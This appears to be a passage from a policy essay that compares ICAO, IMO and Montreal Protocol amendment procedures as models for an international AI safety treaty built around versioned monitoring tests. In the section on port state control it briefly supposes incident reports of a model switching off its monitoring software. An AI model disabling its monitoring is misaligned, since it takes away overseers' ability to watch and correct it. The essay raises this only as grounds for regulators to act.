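Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014, shortly after leaving Kuala Lumpur for Beijing with 239 people aboard (The Japan Times, 2016). ICAO held a special meeting soon afterwards and spent the rest of the year planning a global system to track aircraft in normal flight, in abnormal conditions and in distress. The first two standards had very different histories.

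The simpler standard concerned routine tracking. On 3 February 2015, a conference of member states recommended that airlines track their aircraft at least every 15 minutes. In *States Recommend New Flight Tracking Performance Standard* (2015), ICAO promised an "expedited process" and a draft for governments before the end of the month. The Council had adopted the standard by early December, according to AIN's *ICAO Adopts 15-min. Interval Position Reporting* (2015). It covered commercial aircraft above about 27 tonnes with more than 19 passenger seats, flying over oceans and other remote areas. It became effective in March 2016 and applicable on 8 November 2018.

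The standard was performance-based, meaning it set a result and let airlines choose the technology. Many airlines could use equipment they already had, but governments were less prepared. Two days before the applicability date, Aviation Today (2018) reported that the FAA had published no guidance on the new standard, although the United States sits on ICAO's Council as one of the states "of chief importance in air transport". Similar EU rules for European airlines applied only from 16 December, more than five weeks after ICAO's date.

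The second standard required new equipment. In March 2016 the Council approved a rule that an aircraft in distress must transmit its position at least once a minute, as Reuters' *UN agency toughens realtime tracking for planes after MH370* (2016) reported. The rule covered aircraft above 27 tonnes that received their first airworthiness certificate on or after 1 January 2021, so older aircraft did not need the equipment.

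Manufacturers could not meet that date, and the Council moved it to 2023. Aviation Week's *ICAO Postpones Distress Tracking Mandate* quotes ICAO as saying that industry was not ready, so countries could not realistically enforce the deadline. Aviation Today's *Keeping Track of GADSS* reports that a survey had found no state with specific regulations on distress tracking, according to IATA, the airlines' trade association. Governments had thus accepted the standard by staying silent but had not written it into their own law.

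The pandemic caused a second delay. In July 2022 the Council adopted a revised text that set a new date of 1 January 2025. ICAO's *Guidance on Amendment 48 to Annex 6, Part I* reproduces this text. Even this postponement had to go through the amendment procedure, and ICAO gave states until 18 November 2022 to disapprove it.

Five days before the new date, ICAO's *Status of Contracting States' Implementation of Standards Related to Location* (2024) reported that some manufacturers would miss it too, because certification of the equipment was late. Some governments were already granting exemptions. ICAO left the date unchanged and reminded those governments to declare a difference.

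| | Routine tracking | Distress tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Required interval | 15 minutes | 1 minute |
| Council adoption | By December 2015 | March 2016 |
| Original date for compliance | 8 November 2018 | 1 January 2021 |
| Final date for compliance | 8 November 2018 | 1 January 2025, with national exemptions |
| Time from the loss of MH370 to the final date | 4 years 8 months | Almost 10 years 10 months |

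ICAO wrote both standards fairly quickly. Most of the delay came afterwards, as companies designed and certified equipment and governments passed regulations. The United States partly blamed the dates themselves in *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*, a paper for ICAO's 2022 Assembly. It argued that some were "not achievable from the outset, on a global scale", including those for distress tracking and 25-hour cockpit voice recorders. Before the 2025 Assembly, IATA similarly complained that the long cycle from adoption to applicability is vulnerable to delays in certification and supply, which lead to exemptions and national differences, according to Aviation Business Journal's *IATA'S Long Shopping List Of Expectations For 42nd ICAO Assembly*.

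Some AI standards could avoid this problem. A new version of a test is mostly software, so a developer with enough computing power and staff could run it within weeks. But a standard that required a safety method nobody had yet made to work would face the same problem as distress tracking, because setting a deadline would not produce the method.

The United States suggested that ICAO could first issue a difficult requirement as a recommended practice, learn from its use, and make it a standard later. This approach would suit new AI tests, because testing institutes could try a test on several models and find its faults before any state had to require it. For an urgent risk, though, the trial period would have to be short.

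### Declared differences in an AI treaty

The right to differ would make an AI treaty easier to join. A government that distrusts global regulation, as the Trump administration does, could accept the treaty without letting other states dictate its rules. It would still help write the standards, and it would have to tell the other parties where it departed from them, so they would learn more than if it stayed outside.

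Suppose the treaty in the earlier monitoring-test example follows ICAO's procedure, and State C responds to version 2 of the test by declaring that it will keep using version 1. If a developer in C then releases a model that fails version 2, State A cannot accuse C of a breach. But A knew about the difference in advance and can refuse to recognise C's safety certificate for the model.

Refusing recognition protects a country much better against an unsafe aircraft than against an unsafe AI model. An aircraft has to enter a country's airspace before it can crash there, and the government can keep it out. A model running on servers in C could break into a computer network in A even if nobody in A had bought or approved the model. A developer that used the model only inside the company would also never need a foreign certificate.

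Market pressure might also be weaker for AI. The FAA can restrict foreign airlines because those airlines want American passengers and the United States has plenty of other carriers. The leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so a smaller country that refused their models could lose access to the best systems. A large market such as the EU would have more influence, especially if several governments refused recognition together. Some AI proposals would certify whole jurisdictions, much as the FAA rates foreign aviation authorities.

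The Chicago Convention's rule for the high seas, where states gave up the right to differ, is a better precedent for the most dangerous AI systems. No single government could contain the consequences of differences there, and the same is true of severe cross-border harm from AI. A treaty could let states declare stricter rules (Category A) or equivalent methods (Category B) for every standard, but forbid less protective rules (Category C) for a list of tests concerning such harm. Someone other than the declaring state would also have to decide whether a method was equivalent. Otherwise a state could describe a less protective test as another way of reaching the same objective. Governments that value the right to differ would resist the ban, so the list would probably have to be short and precise.

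Negotiators of an AI agreement should not copy the Convention's exemption for older designs. Article 41 exempts an aircraft type from new airworthiness standards if its maker submits the prototype for certification less than three years after ICAO adopts them. This makes sense for an industry that spends years designing an aircraft and then sells it for decades. In AI, a three-year exemption would cover several generations of models, including some that nobody had started to build when the standard was adopted.

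A state should also declare a difference before its developers release a model under the weaker rule, and the treaty body should publish the declaration the same day. If publication took 22 months, as it did on average in the cases ICAO analysed, the developer would probably have replaced the model before other governments learned that it had met a lower standard.

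## Shipping: IMO codes and acceptance by silence

Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety. The treaty relied on explicit acceptance, so an amendment had no effect until enough parties, usually two thirds in treaties of that period, had declared that they accepted it. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the six sets received enough acceptances to enter into force.

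In 1974 governments put all six amendments into a new SOLAS convention, so they do not seem to have disliked them. The problem was the acceptance rule. An amendment needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and that number rose as more states joined, so amending a widely adopted treaty usually took more acceptances than bringing it into force had. A government that never acted on an amendment held it back as much as one that opposed it.

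The 1974 convention made silence count as acceptance. Under its tacit acceptance procedure, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object first. IMO reports that amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

### How Article VIII works

Article VIII of SOLAS allows tacit acceptance of amendments to every chapter of the annex except Chapter I. These chapters hold most of the technical rules. Amendments to Chapter I, which contains general provisions, and to the main articles need explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties. The legal database i-law reproduces Article VIII in *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*.

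A government starts the process by sending a proposal to the IMO's Secretary-General, who must circulate it at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Every party to SOLAS can take part in the "expanded" committee that meets to consider it, even if that party is not an IMO member. Adoption needs the votes of two thirds of the parties present and voting, and at least a third of all parties must be present.

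The acceptance period then begins. It lasts two years unless the committee, again by two thirds, chooses a different length, which cannot be less than one year. The amendment fails if either of these groups objects within the period:

- more than a third of the parties
- parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of the size of ships

If neither happens, the amendment enters into force six months after the period ends. An amendment therefore takes at least 18 months from adoption to become binding, and 30 months by default.

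A party can also object for itself alone. If it objects within the acceptance period, the amendment does not bind it until it withdraws the objection. This right is narrower than the right to declare a difference at ICAO, which a state can use at any time, because a SOLAS party that misses the deadline has to comply.

A state that objects also takes a risk, because parties that accepted the amendment may refuse to recognise its ship certificates on the matters the amendment covers. A government that only needs more time can instead give notice, before the amendment enters into force, that it will delay applying the amendment for up to a year. The other parties must keep recognising its certificates during that period.

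IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* shows routine changes going through these steps, including new rules on testing lifeboats and permission to inspect the hulls of tankers and bulk carriers remotely.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Committee approves the drafts | June 2025 |
| IMO circulates them to governments | September and October 2025 |
| Expanded committee adopts them | May 2026 |
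| Acceptance period ends | 1 July 2027 |
| Amendments enter into force | 1 January 2028 |

Most of these drafts had received no comments, yet they still need about two and a half years to go from approval to binding force. Part of the delay is the IMO's own choice, because in 2014 the committee returned to a four-year cycle for bringing SOLAS amendments into force (IMO, *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention*, 2014). Some rules, including those on dangerous goods, are exempt from this cycle.

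Governments can reduce the delay by applying a new rule early. In June 2025 the committee adopted safer arrangements for pilots boarding ships, to take effect in January 2028, and IMO's *Voluntary early implementation of the amendments to SOLAS regulation V/23* (2025) allows states to start sooner. This works where early compliance costs little, but an AI developer competing with foreign rivals would have less reason to volunteer.

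### How a code becomes binding

The IMO puts many of its detailed rules in codes, which are documents outside the treaty. A code can begin as advice and become binding when a SOLAS chapter requires ships to comply with it.

The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which covers how shipping companies manage safety on board and ashore, took this route. In the late 1980s, accident investigations were finding major errors by management, according to IMO's *ISM Code* (2018), and in 1987 the IMO's Assembly asked for guidelines. The Assembly adopted the code in November 1993. The following year, governments added a chapter to SOLAS that made the code mandatory from 1 July 1998, almost 11 years after the Assembly's first request.

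Changes to the ISM Code now go through Article VIII, as changes to the SOLAS annex do. The time they take to come into effect has varied. i-law lists amendments from 2008 that took effect in July 2010, and others from 2005 that did not take effect until January 2009.

SOLAS links to a code through a moving reference with a condition attached. For example, a new chapter on ships that carry workers to offshore sites, published by the UK government (2026), requires compliance with a code "as may be amended", provided that the amendments go through the Article VIII procedure. The committee therefore cannot bind anyone just by publishing a new edition. Each party gets a period in which to object, as it would if the rules were in the treaty itself.

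An AI treaty could use the same formula for a test that an outside body writes. For example, it could name a monitoring test published by a group of national testing institutes, "as may be amended", provided that each new version goes through tacit acceptance. The institutes could do the technical work and revise the test at any time, but governments would decide which versions bound them.

### The code for autonomous ships

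The IMO is now following the same path with a code for ships with little or no crew. Its committees began studying in 2018 how existing rules would apply to such ships, according to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships. It took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary code.

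The code covers ships that use AI and ships steered from shore. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes it as goal-based, meaning it sets results to achieve, such as the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, though parts are more prescriptive. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even when working from an office on land.

An "experience-building phase" follows, in which governments try the code and report what they learn. The committee plans to develop the mandatory version in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030, so that it can enter into force on 1 January 2032, 14 years after the work began.

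Several delegations told the committee in May that 2032 looked unrealistic and suggested 2036, the next date in the four-year cycle. The working group admitted that the timetable was ambitious but kept it. The group had run out of time to discuss how the experience-building phase would work, and the committee postponed that discussion until December. One Sea, an industry association for autonomous shipping, had asked for strict timelines. Others argued that the 2030 target should not come before the quality of the rules.

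This sequence resembles the American proposal that ICAO begin with recommended practices. A long trial is acceptable in shipping because few crewless ships are in service, and those few must still comply with SOLAS. But companies already use frontier AI models widely, and no binding safety convention applies while governments gain experience. A trial of an AI test would therefore have to last months rather than years, with an end date fixed at the start.

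### Flag states and port inspections

The IMO has no power to enforce its conventions. Enforcement falls mainly to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. The flag state puts IMO rules into its own law, makes sure its ships comply and sets the penalties. For example, the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore (2025) announced that Singapore would implement one set of SOLAS-related amendments through its merchant shipping regulations.

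A flag state may be lax, or far from where its ships sail, so SOLAS also gives powers to the countries those ships visit. Port officials normally accept a foreign ship's certificates. But if they have "clear grounds" for believing that the ship or its equipment does not match those certificates, they must stop it from sailing until it can sail safely. This system is called port state control. However, only the flag state can impose a penalty for an offence in international waters.

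The IMO supervises the governments themselves to some extent. It audits each member state about every seven years, and since 1997 it has also had the authority to examine how states train and certify seafarers.

For AI, a data centre may be the closest equivalent to a port. A developer in one country often runs its models on servers in another, and the host government could treat the developer's home state much as a port authority treats a flag state. It would accept the home state's safety certificate unless it had clear grounds for doubt, such as incident reports of a model switching off its monitoring software. If it had such grounds, it could order the data centre to stop running the model.

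That would reach some models that a refusal to recognise certificates would miss, because the host can act even if nobody in its territory uses the model. It would not reach a developer that keeps its models on servers at home. Inspectors would also have a harder job than port inspectors, because a dangerous tendency in a model is much harder to see than a missing lifeboat.

### Industry influence

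Shipping companies do not vote at the IMO, but their associations attend its meetings as observers and propose text. To write the certificates for autonomous ships, for example, the working group started from a Chinese draft and took account of comments from the United Kingdom and from IACS, an association of classification societies. These societies inspect and certify ships for many flag states, so they were helping to design forms they may later have to fill in. They know the subject well and also have a commercial interest in it.

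Industry sometimes pushes for stricter rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how shipping groups joined climate-vulnerable states in pressing the IMO for more ambitious emissions targets after 2018. Part of the motive was commercial, since a ship lasts 20 to 25 years and owners did not want to order vessels that later climate rules would make unprofitable. AI developers replace their models far more often, so they have less to gain from knowing what the rules will be in twenty years.

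Lobbying has achieved less when powerful governments disagree. In November 2026, nine trade groups representing every part of the shipping industry jointly called for a global climate rule (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Must Provide Global Net-Zero Framework, Say Industry Trade Groups*, 2026), but they did not get one. In April 2025, governments had already excluded observers, including the shipowners' association BIMCO, from the closed-door negotiation of the central compromise.

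### The Net-Zero Framework

The rule those groups wanted is the Net-Zero Framework, a set of draft amendments to Annex VI of MARPOL, the IMO's convention on pollution from ships. It would limit the greenhouse gases a ship's fuel may produce per unit of energy and tighten that limit each year. A ship that exceeded the limit would have to use credits from cleaner ships or pay into a new IMO fund. The fund would reward ships with very low emissions and help developing countries. The rules would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which cause more than 85% of the sector's emissions.

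MARPOL's tacit acceptance procedure is slightly faster than the one in SOLAS. The IMO explains that only the 108 parties to Annex VI can vote on adopting an amendment, and that two thirds of those voting yes or no must support it. The acceptance period can be as short as ten months. The amendment fails if at least a third of the parties (currently 36) object, or if the objectors hold half of world tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the acceptance period ends and binds every party that has not objected.

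The IMO usually decides by consensus, but in April 2025, after a week of hard negotiation, Saudi Arabia called for a vote on the framework. The United States had already withdrawn its delegation (Carbon Brief, *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*). The framework passed by 63 votes to 16 (India Shipping News, *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*). This vote only approved the draft for circulation, and many states abstained. The shipowners' association BIMCO called the support "less than impressive" in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025).

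The Marine Environment Protection Committee met in London from 14 to 17 October 2025 to decide whether to adopt the Net-Zero Framework. Before the meeting, the United States had threatened tariffs and port charges in response to the framework, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). On 15 October, the US delegation asked the committee to use explicit instead of tacit acceptance. This would have required two thirds of the parties, with at least half of world tonnage, to declare their acceptance before the framework could take effect.

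MARPOL allows the committee to choose explicit acceptance for an annex amendment, although it almost never does. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reported that most of the countries that spoke wanted to keep the usual acceptance by silence, but China appeared to favour explicit acceptance even though it had backed the framework the day before. This suggests that a government can support a rule and still object to being bound to it by silence.

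The committee never voted on the question. On the Friday, Brazil requested a vote on adopting the framework, and Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year. Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* explains that the motion to adjourn came first because IMO rules give procedural votes precedence. The motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent, according to CIMAC (2025), an association of engine makers. China and India voted to adjourn. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea, which had all supported the framework in April, abstained.

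Adjournment needs only a simple majority, but adoption needs two thirds. If the same 106 states had voted the same way on adoption, supporters of the framework would have had 49 of the 71 votes they needed. The comparison is rough, because some of those states were not parties to Annex VI and some that wanted a delay might have voted for it if forced to choose.

The extra year did not produce agreement, and the IMO deferred the framework again in December 2026. The trade site Sea and Job reported that the United States, in a submission to the committee's spring meeting, remained "strongly opposed" and pointed to a "clear lack of consensus". By late November several delegations were arguing that Annex VI could not contain compulsory payments. The IMO had set aside 4 December to resume the adjourned session. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026)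 reported on 30 November that the day would go instead to the regular committee, which was not the body due to adopt the framework.

On 4 December governments put off the decision for the second time, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). They left with a three-page outline and no legal text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the framework's two levels of targets with a single level that would split in two at some later date. The outline also includes an option for companies to invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into the fund.

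American pressure had continued during the talks. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the plan. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided result could make it harder to write guidelines and set up verification later. Negotiators will return to the text in April 2027. The rules were first planned to enter into force in March 2027, but could now do so in 2029, with compliance from 2030.

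### Whether silence should bind states to a carbon price

The United States argued for explicit acceptance by citing the division among governments and the framework's potential cost. Its delegation described the usual procedure as a way to "stifle debate on this unprecedented proposal". Tacit acceptance had developed for rules on things like lifeboats and fuel tanks, and a worldwide charge on emissions was new. Even BIMCO, which wants the IMO to keep using tacit acceptance, agreed that the framework was not comparable to what MARPOL normally contains.

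Some governments also objected that much of the framework did not exist yet. King & Spalding's *Impacts of postponed IMO vote on global carbon pricing rules on shipping* reports their concern that it left important future rules to the IMO's Secretariat without enough control by states. A state that stayed silent would have accepted rules that had not yet been decided.

Supporters replied that the IMO had used tacit acceptance for more than 50 years and that nobody had questioned its use here until two days before the planned vote. They also expected that requiring explicit acceptance would stop the framework from entering into force. "Explicit acceptance sometimes simply does not work," Brazil's delegation said, and the history of SOLAS supports this claim. The World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, warned of uncertainty lasting "years or decades". Two academics, Christiaan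 De Beukelaer and Beatriz Martinez Romera, argued in Lloyd's List's *What are the procedural options for the Net-Zero Framework?* that the result would be a "zombie", adopted but unlikely ever to take effect. They feared that later proposals would then also face demands for explicit acceptance.

The framework's fixed dates were also a drafting problem, because they began just after the 16-month tacit procedure would have ended. BIMCO pointed out that under explicit acceptance, some requirements might have become retroactive by the time they entered into force. The IMO's lawyers had advised that MARPOL could include an economic measure if its parties so decided. The IMO also says the charge is not a global tax, because what a ship pays depends on its performance and the money goes to a dedicated fund instead of national treasuries.

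The supporters had the stronger case on whether the procedure was fair to opponents. Any party could have objected and stayed out, although its ships would still have needed to call at ports in countries that applied the rules. If 36 of the 57 states that voted to adjourn were parties to Annex VI, they could have defeated the framework by objecting within ten months.

The opponents had a stronger argument about what silence means. A government that says nothing about a new lifeboat test probably has no complaint, but if it says nothing about a new international fund, its parliament may never have discussed the matter. It would be reasonable to require explicit acceptance the first time a treaty introduces a charge, and to use tacit acceptance for later changes to the rate. It is best to settle this when the treaty is written. In SOLAS, the procedure depends on which part of the treaty an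 amendment changes, so there is nothing to argue about later. MARPOL left the choice of procedure to the committee, and opponents of the framework took advantage of that.

### What an AI treaty could take from shipping

Tacit acceptance works well against neglect, which defeated the amendments of 1966 to 1973. It helps much less against opposition, because governments that strongly dislike a change can fight it before adoption, as they did in London. In an AI treaty, it would probably help with routine updates to tests, but very little if the United States or China objected to the whole idea of an update.

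The SOLAS periods would be too long for an AI treaty. In the earlier example, version 2 of the monitoring test appears in January 2030. If governments adopted it that month under Article VIII, it would become binding in July 2032 by default, and in July 2031 at the earliest. These periods suit an industry that has to refit ships, but the treaty could set much shorter ones.

Deciding which AI rules count as technical would be harder than deciding which shipping rules do. A new pass mark may cost a developer billions of dollars if the leading model at the time fails it, even though the change looks routine. Governments could limit tacit acceptance to tests for dangers that the treaty already names, and require explicit acceptance for new kinds of duty, such as a fee or a cap on the computing power used in training. Some disputes would remain, but fewer than if a committee had to choose the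 procedure each time.

An AI treaty would also need something to replace tonnage. The tonnage rule stops many states with few ships from imposing rules on the states that must apply them to most of the world's fleet. Tonnage is an imperfect measure because it counts ships where owners register them rather than where the owners are based. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register roughly two fifths of world tonnage, much of it for foreign companies. But registers are public, so governments can at least agree on the figures.

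| Possible measure for AI | States that would gain weight | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power located in the state | Hosts of large data centres | Counts chips that foreign developers rent, and states may hide military capacity |
| Computing power that the state's developers use anywhere | Home states of the leading developers | Relies on company figures that outsiders cannot easily check |
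| Number of frontier models released | Home states of the leading developers | Counts a small update the same as a major new model |
| Population | Large states, whether or not they develop AI | Reflects who might suffer harm, not who must do the testing |

The computing power that a state's developers use is probably the best match, since those developers and their government would have to carry out the tests. Its drawback is concentration. If developers in State A used 60% of the world's AI computing power, and the rule let half of the total block an update, State A could block every update alone. No flag state can do that at the IMO.

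Capping each state at 30 points would reduce the problem. The total would fall to 70 and the blocking threshold to 35. A would need allies with at least five points to block an update, and B could block one without A only if states holding 15 of the remaining 20 points joined it.

Even with a cap, A could object for itself, and the new test would then not apply to the developers using 60% of the world's computing power. A flag state that objects faces pressure from every port its ships visit, but A's developers could keep their models on servers at home. Negotiators may therefore gain more from limiting each state's right to opt out of the most important tests than from refining the weights.

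## The ozone layer: Montreal Protocol adjustments that bind every party

At their meetings, the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals that the treaty already controls. These changes, called adjustments, bind every party, including those that opposed them.

The ozone layer shields life on Earth from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The main threat to it came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

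The protocol limits how much of each group of chemicals a country may produce and consume in a year. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. To calculate each total, countries multiply the tonnage of each chemical in the group by its ozone-depleting potential and add up the results. A chemical's ozone-depleting potential is the damage one tonne of it does compared with one tonne of a standard CFC.

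### From assessment to binding limit

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out the procedure for an adjustment:

1. The parties assess the existing limits at least every four years. Article 6 requires them to convene expert panels at least a year beforehand, and they must base any adjustment on these assessments.
2. The Secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
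3. At the meeting, the parties make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they can vote as a last resort. Adoption takes two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the other parties that vote.
5. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, notifies all parties. The adjustment enters into force six months later unless the decision sets another date.

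No government has to ratify an adjustment. The six months run from the notification, so adjustments take effect slightly more than six months after adoption. The parties adopted one set in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and the notification followed on 5 February 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995). Most of the changes therefore took effect "for all Parties" on 5 August, almost eight months after adoption. The most recent set, adopted in Quito, took about seven and a half months to enter into force for Canada, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019).

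Article 18 bans reservations, which are declarations that exclude a treaty term for one state. A government that cannot accept an adjustment can only leave the protocol. Withdrawal takes effect a year after a party gives notice, but an adjustment normally takes effect six months after the parties are notified of it. Even a party that gave notice of withdrawal on the day it was notified would be bound by the adjustment for about six months.

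### The double majority

The voting rule used to favour the largest users of the chemicals. In the original text, printed in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, similar to the IMO's tonnage rule. Governments replaced this requirement with the double majority in 1990, as the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) records.

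If 150 parties vote, 110 of them developing countries, a two-thirds majority is 100 votes. The developing countries could reach that total alone, but the adjustment would still fail unless at least 21 of the other 40 parties supported it. Those 40 richer parties would need 60 developing countries to reach 100, and 60 is already a majority of the developing group. With these numbers, requiring a majority in each group protects only the richer minority. Developing countries gained more from the end of weighting by consumption.

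The parties appear never to have held such a vote, because they have always reached consensus. The possibility of a vote still matters, because a government that blocks consensus could be outvoted.

An AI treaty could divide its parties into states whose developers build frontier models and all other states. But the first group might contain only the United States and China, and because a majority of two is two, each would have a veto. The double majority protects each group from being outvoted by the others, and it works best when no group is so small that one member can block a decision.

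### CFCs from a 50% cut to zero

The 1987 text required developed countries to freeze their consumption of the five main CFCs at the 1986 level, and to cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Two adjustments then replaced those cuts with a complete phase-out.

In London in June 1990, the parties agreed on limits of 50% in 1995, 15% in 1997 and zero in 2000. In the same adjustment, they promised to review the schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). At that review, in Copenhagen, they tightened the limits to 25% in 1994 and zero in 1996, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992) sets out.

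Take a developed country that consumed 1,000 weighted tonnes in 1986. Leaving aside exemptions, its limits under each version would have been as follows.

| Year | 1987 text | London adjustment | Copenhagen adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 800 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 1995 | 800 | 500 | 250 |
| 1996 | 800 | 500 | 0 |
| 1997 | 800 | 150 | 0 |
| 1998 | 650 | 150 | 0 |
| 1999 | 500 | 150 | 0 |
| 2000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
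| Total | 4,850 | 2,450 | 500 |

(The 1987 limits ran from July to June, so the figure for 1998 combines half a year at each rate.)

Two adjustments removed about 90% of the CFCs that the original treaty would have allowed this country over seven years. The first loosened the 1987 text in one respect by dropping the 20% cut due in mid-1993. The Copenhagen adjustment, which replaced that looser limit, entered into force on 22 September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Companies had about 13 months between its adoption and the first new limit.

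The London meeting also agreed to control more chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride and additional CFCs, but this required an amendment. The London adjustments took effect in March 1991, while the London Amendment entered into force in August 1992, and only for parties that had ratified it. Later adjustments to the limits on the added chemicals bound only parties to that amendment. "Binding on all parties" therefore means binding on all parties that have accepted control of the chemical.

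### The faster HCFC phase-out of 2007

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also destroy ozone, but less of it. Governments brought HCFCs into the protocol by amendment in 1992. The Atmosphere Division's *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) gives the first schedule for phasing them out in developed countries. In 1995 the parties gave developing countries until 2040 to do the same.

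The parties sped up both schedules by adjustment in September 2007, on the treaty's twentieth anniversary. The terms are in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*. The table shows consumption limits as a share of each group's baseline.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries, 2010 | 35% | 25% |
| Developed countries, 2015 | 10% | 10% |
| Developed countries, from 2020 | 0.5% until 2030 | Zero, with up to 0.5% for servicing until 2030 |
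| Developing countries, freeze | 2016 | 2013 |
| Developing countries, 2020 | No cut | 65% |
| Developing countries, 2025 | No cut | 32.5% |
| Developing countries, phase-out | 2040 | 2030, with an average of 2.5% for servicing until 2040 |

Developing countries accepted most of the change to the consumption limits, since their phase-out moved forward by ten years. In return, the parties promised them "stable and sufficient" funding for the extra costs. One weakness of the deal was that it set their baseline as the average of 2009 and 2010, which were still in the future. A country could therefore raise its limit by using more HCFCs in those years. An AI treaty that based limits on a developer's future use of computing power would create the same incentive.

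Adjustments can also relax a rule. In Quito in 2018, the parties let developed countries use part of their 0.5% allowance to service fire protection equipment, make rocket engines and treat burns.

### Why hydrofluorocarbons needed an amendment

Article 2(10) covers the addition of new chemicals. The 1987 text seemed to offer a quick way to do this, since it provided that a decision to add one would become effective once two thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. The London Amendment deleted that sentence. New chemicals now go through the amendment procedure of the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, the protocol's parent treaty, and each party must ratify the change before it is bound. (The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is a separate agreement.)

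The latest use of this procedure concerned hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in much cooling equipment. HFCs do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. After seven years of negotiation, governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016 to control them. The Kigali Amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019, and 175 parties had ratified it by October 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported 176 ratifications by mid-November, which left 22 parties outside the amendment.

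The amendment requires most developed countries to cut HFCs to 15% of their baseline by 2036. Most developing countries must reach 20% by 2045, and a second group must reach 15% by 2047. World HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, so the agreement appears to be working even without universal ratification.

Governments can tighten these limits without repeating the whole process. The Ozone Secretariat's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* shows that HFC limits are now open to adjustment, as are the global warming potentials that convert each gas into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Adding a chemical to the list requires ratification, but once a party has ratified, other parties can help decide how fast it must phase out the chemical.

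### Who sits on the panels

Three standing panels prepare the assessments under Article 6. One covers the state of the ozone layer, and another covers the effects of ozone loss on people and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), covers what industry can do and at what cost. TEAP has committees for particular uses, such as refrigeration, foams and fire protection. The parties cannot easily judge a company's claim that it has no substitute for a chemical, so they ask TEAP to assess it.

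Parties nominate candidates for TEAP and its committees. In the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP expertise required* (2026), the panel lists the skills it will need when current members' terms end, so that governments can propose suitable people. Members, who include academics and company employees, must follow a code of conduct and publish their interests. For example, the Ozone Secretariat's *Refrigeration TOC Members* includes the declaration of Omar Abdelaziz, an associate professor at the American University in Cairo who co-chairs the refrigeration committee.

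The panels advise the parties, who decide whether to adopt adjustments. Full assessments come out every four years, but TEAP also issues progress reports in between, and the parties have adopted adjustments more often than every four years, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997 and 1999. An AI treaty could set up its own expert panels, but they would need to report much more often, because four years between full assessments would be far too long for AI.

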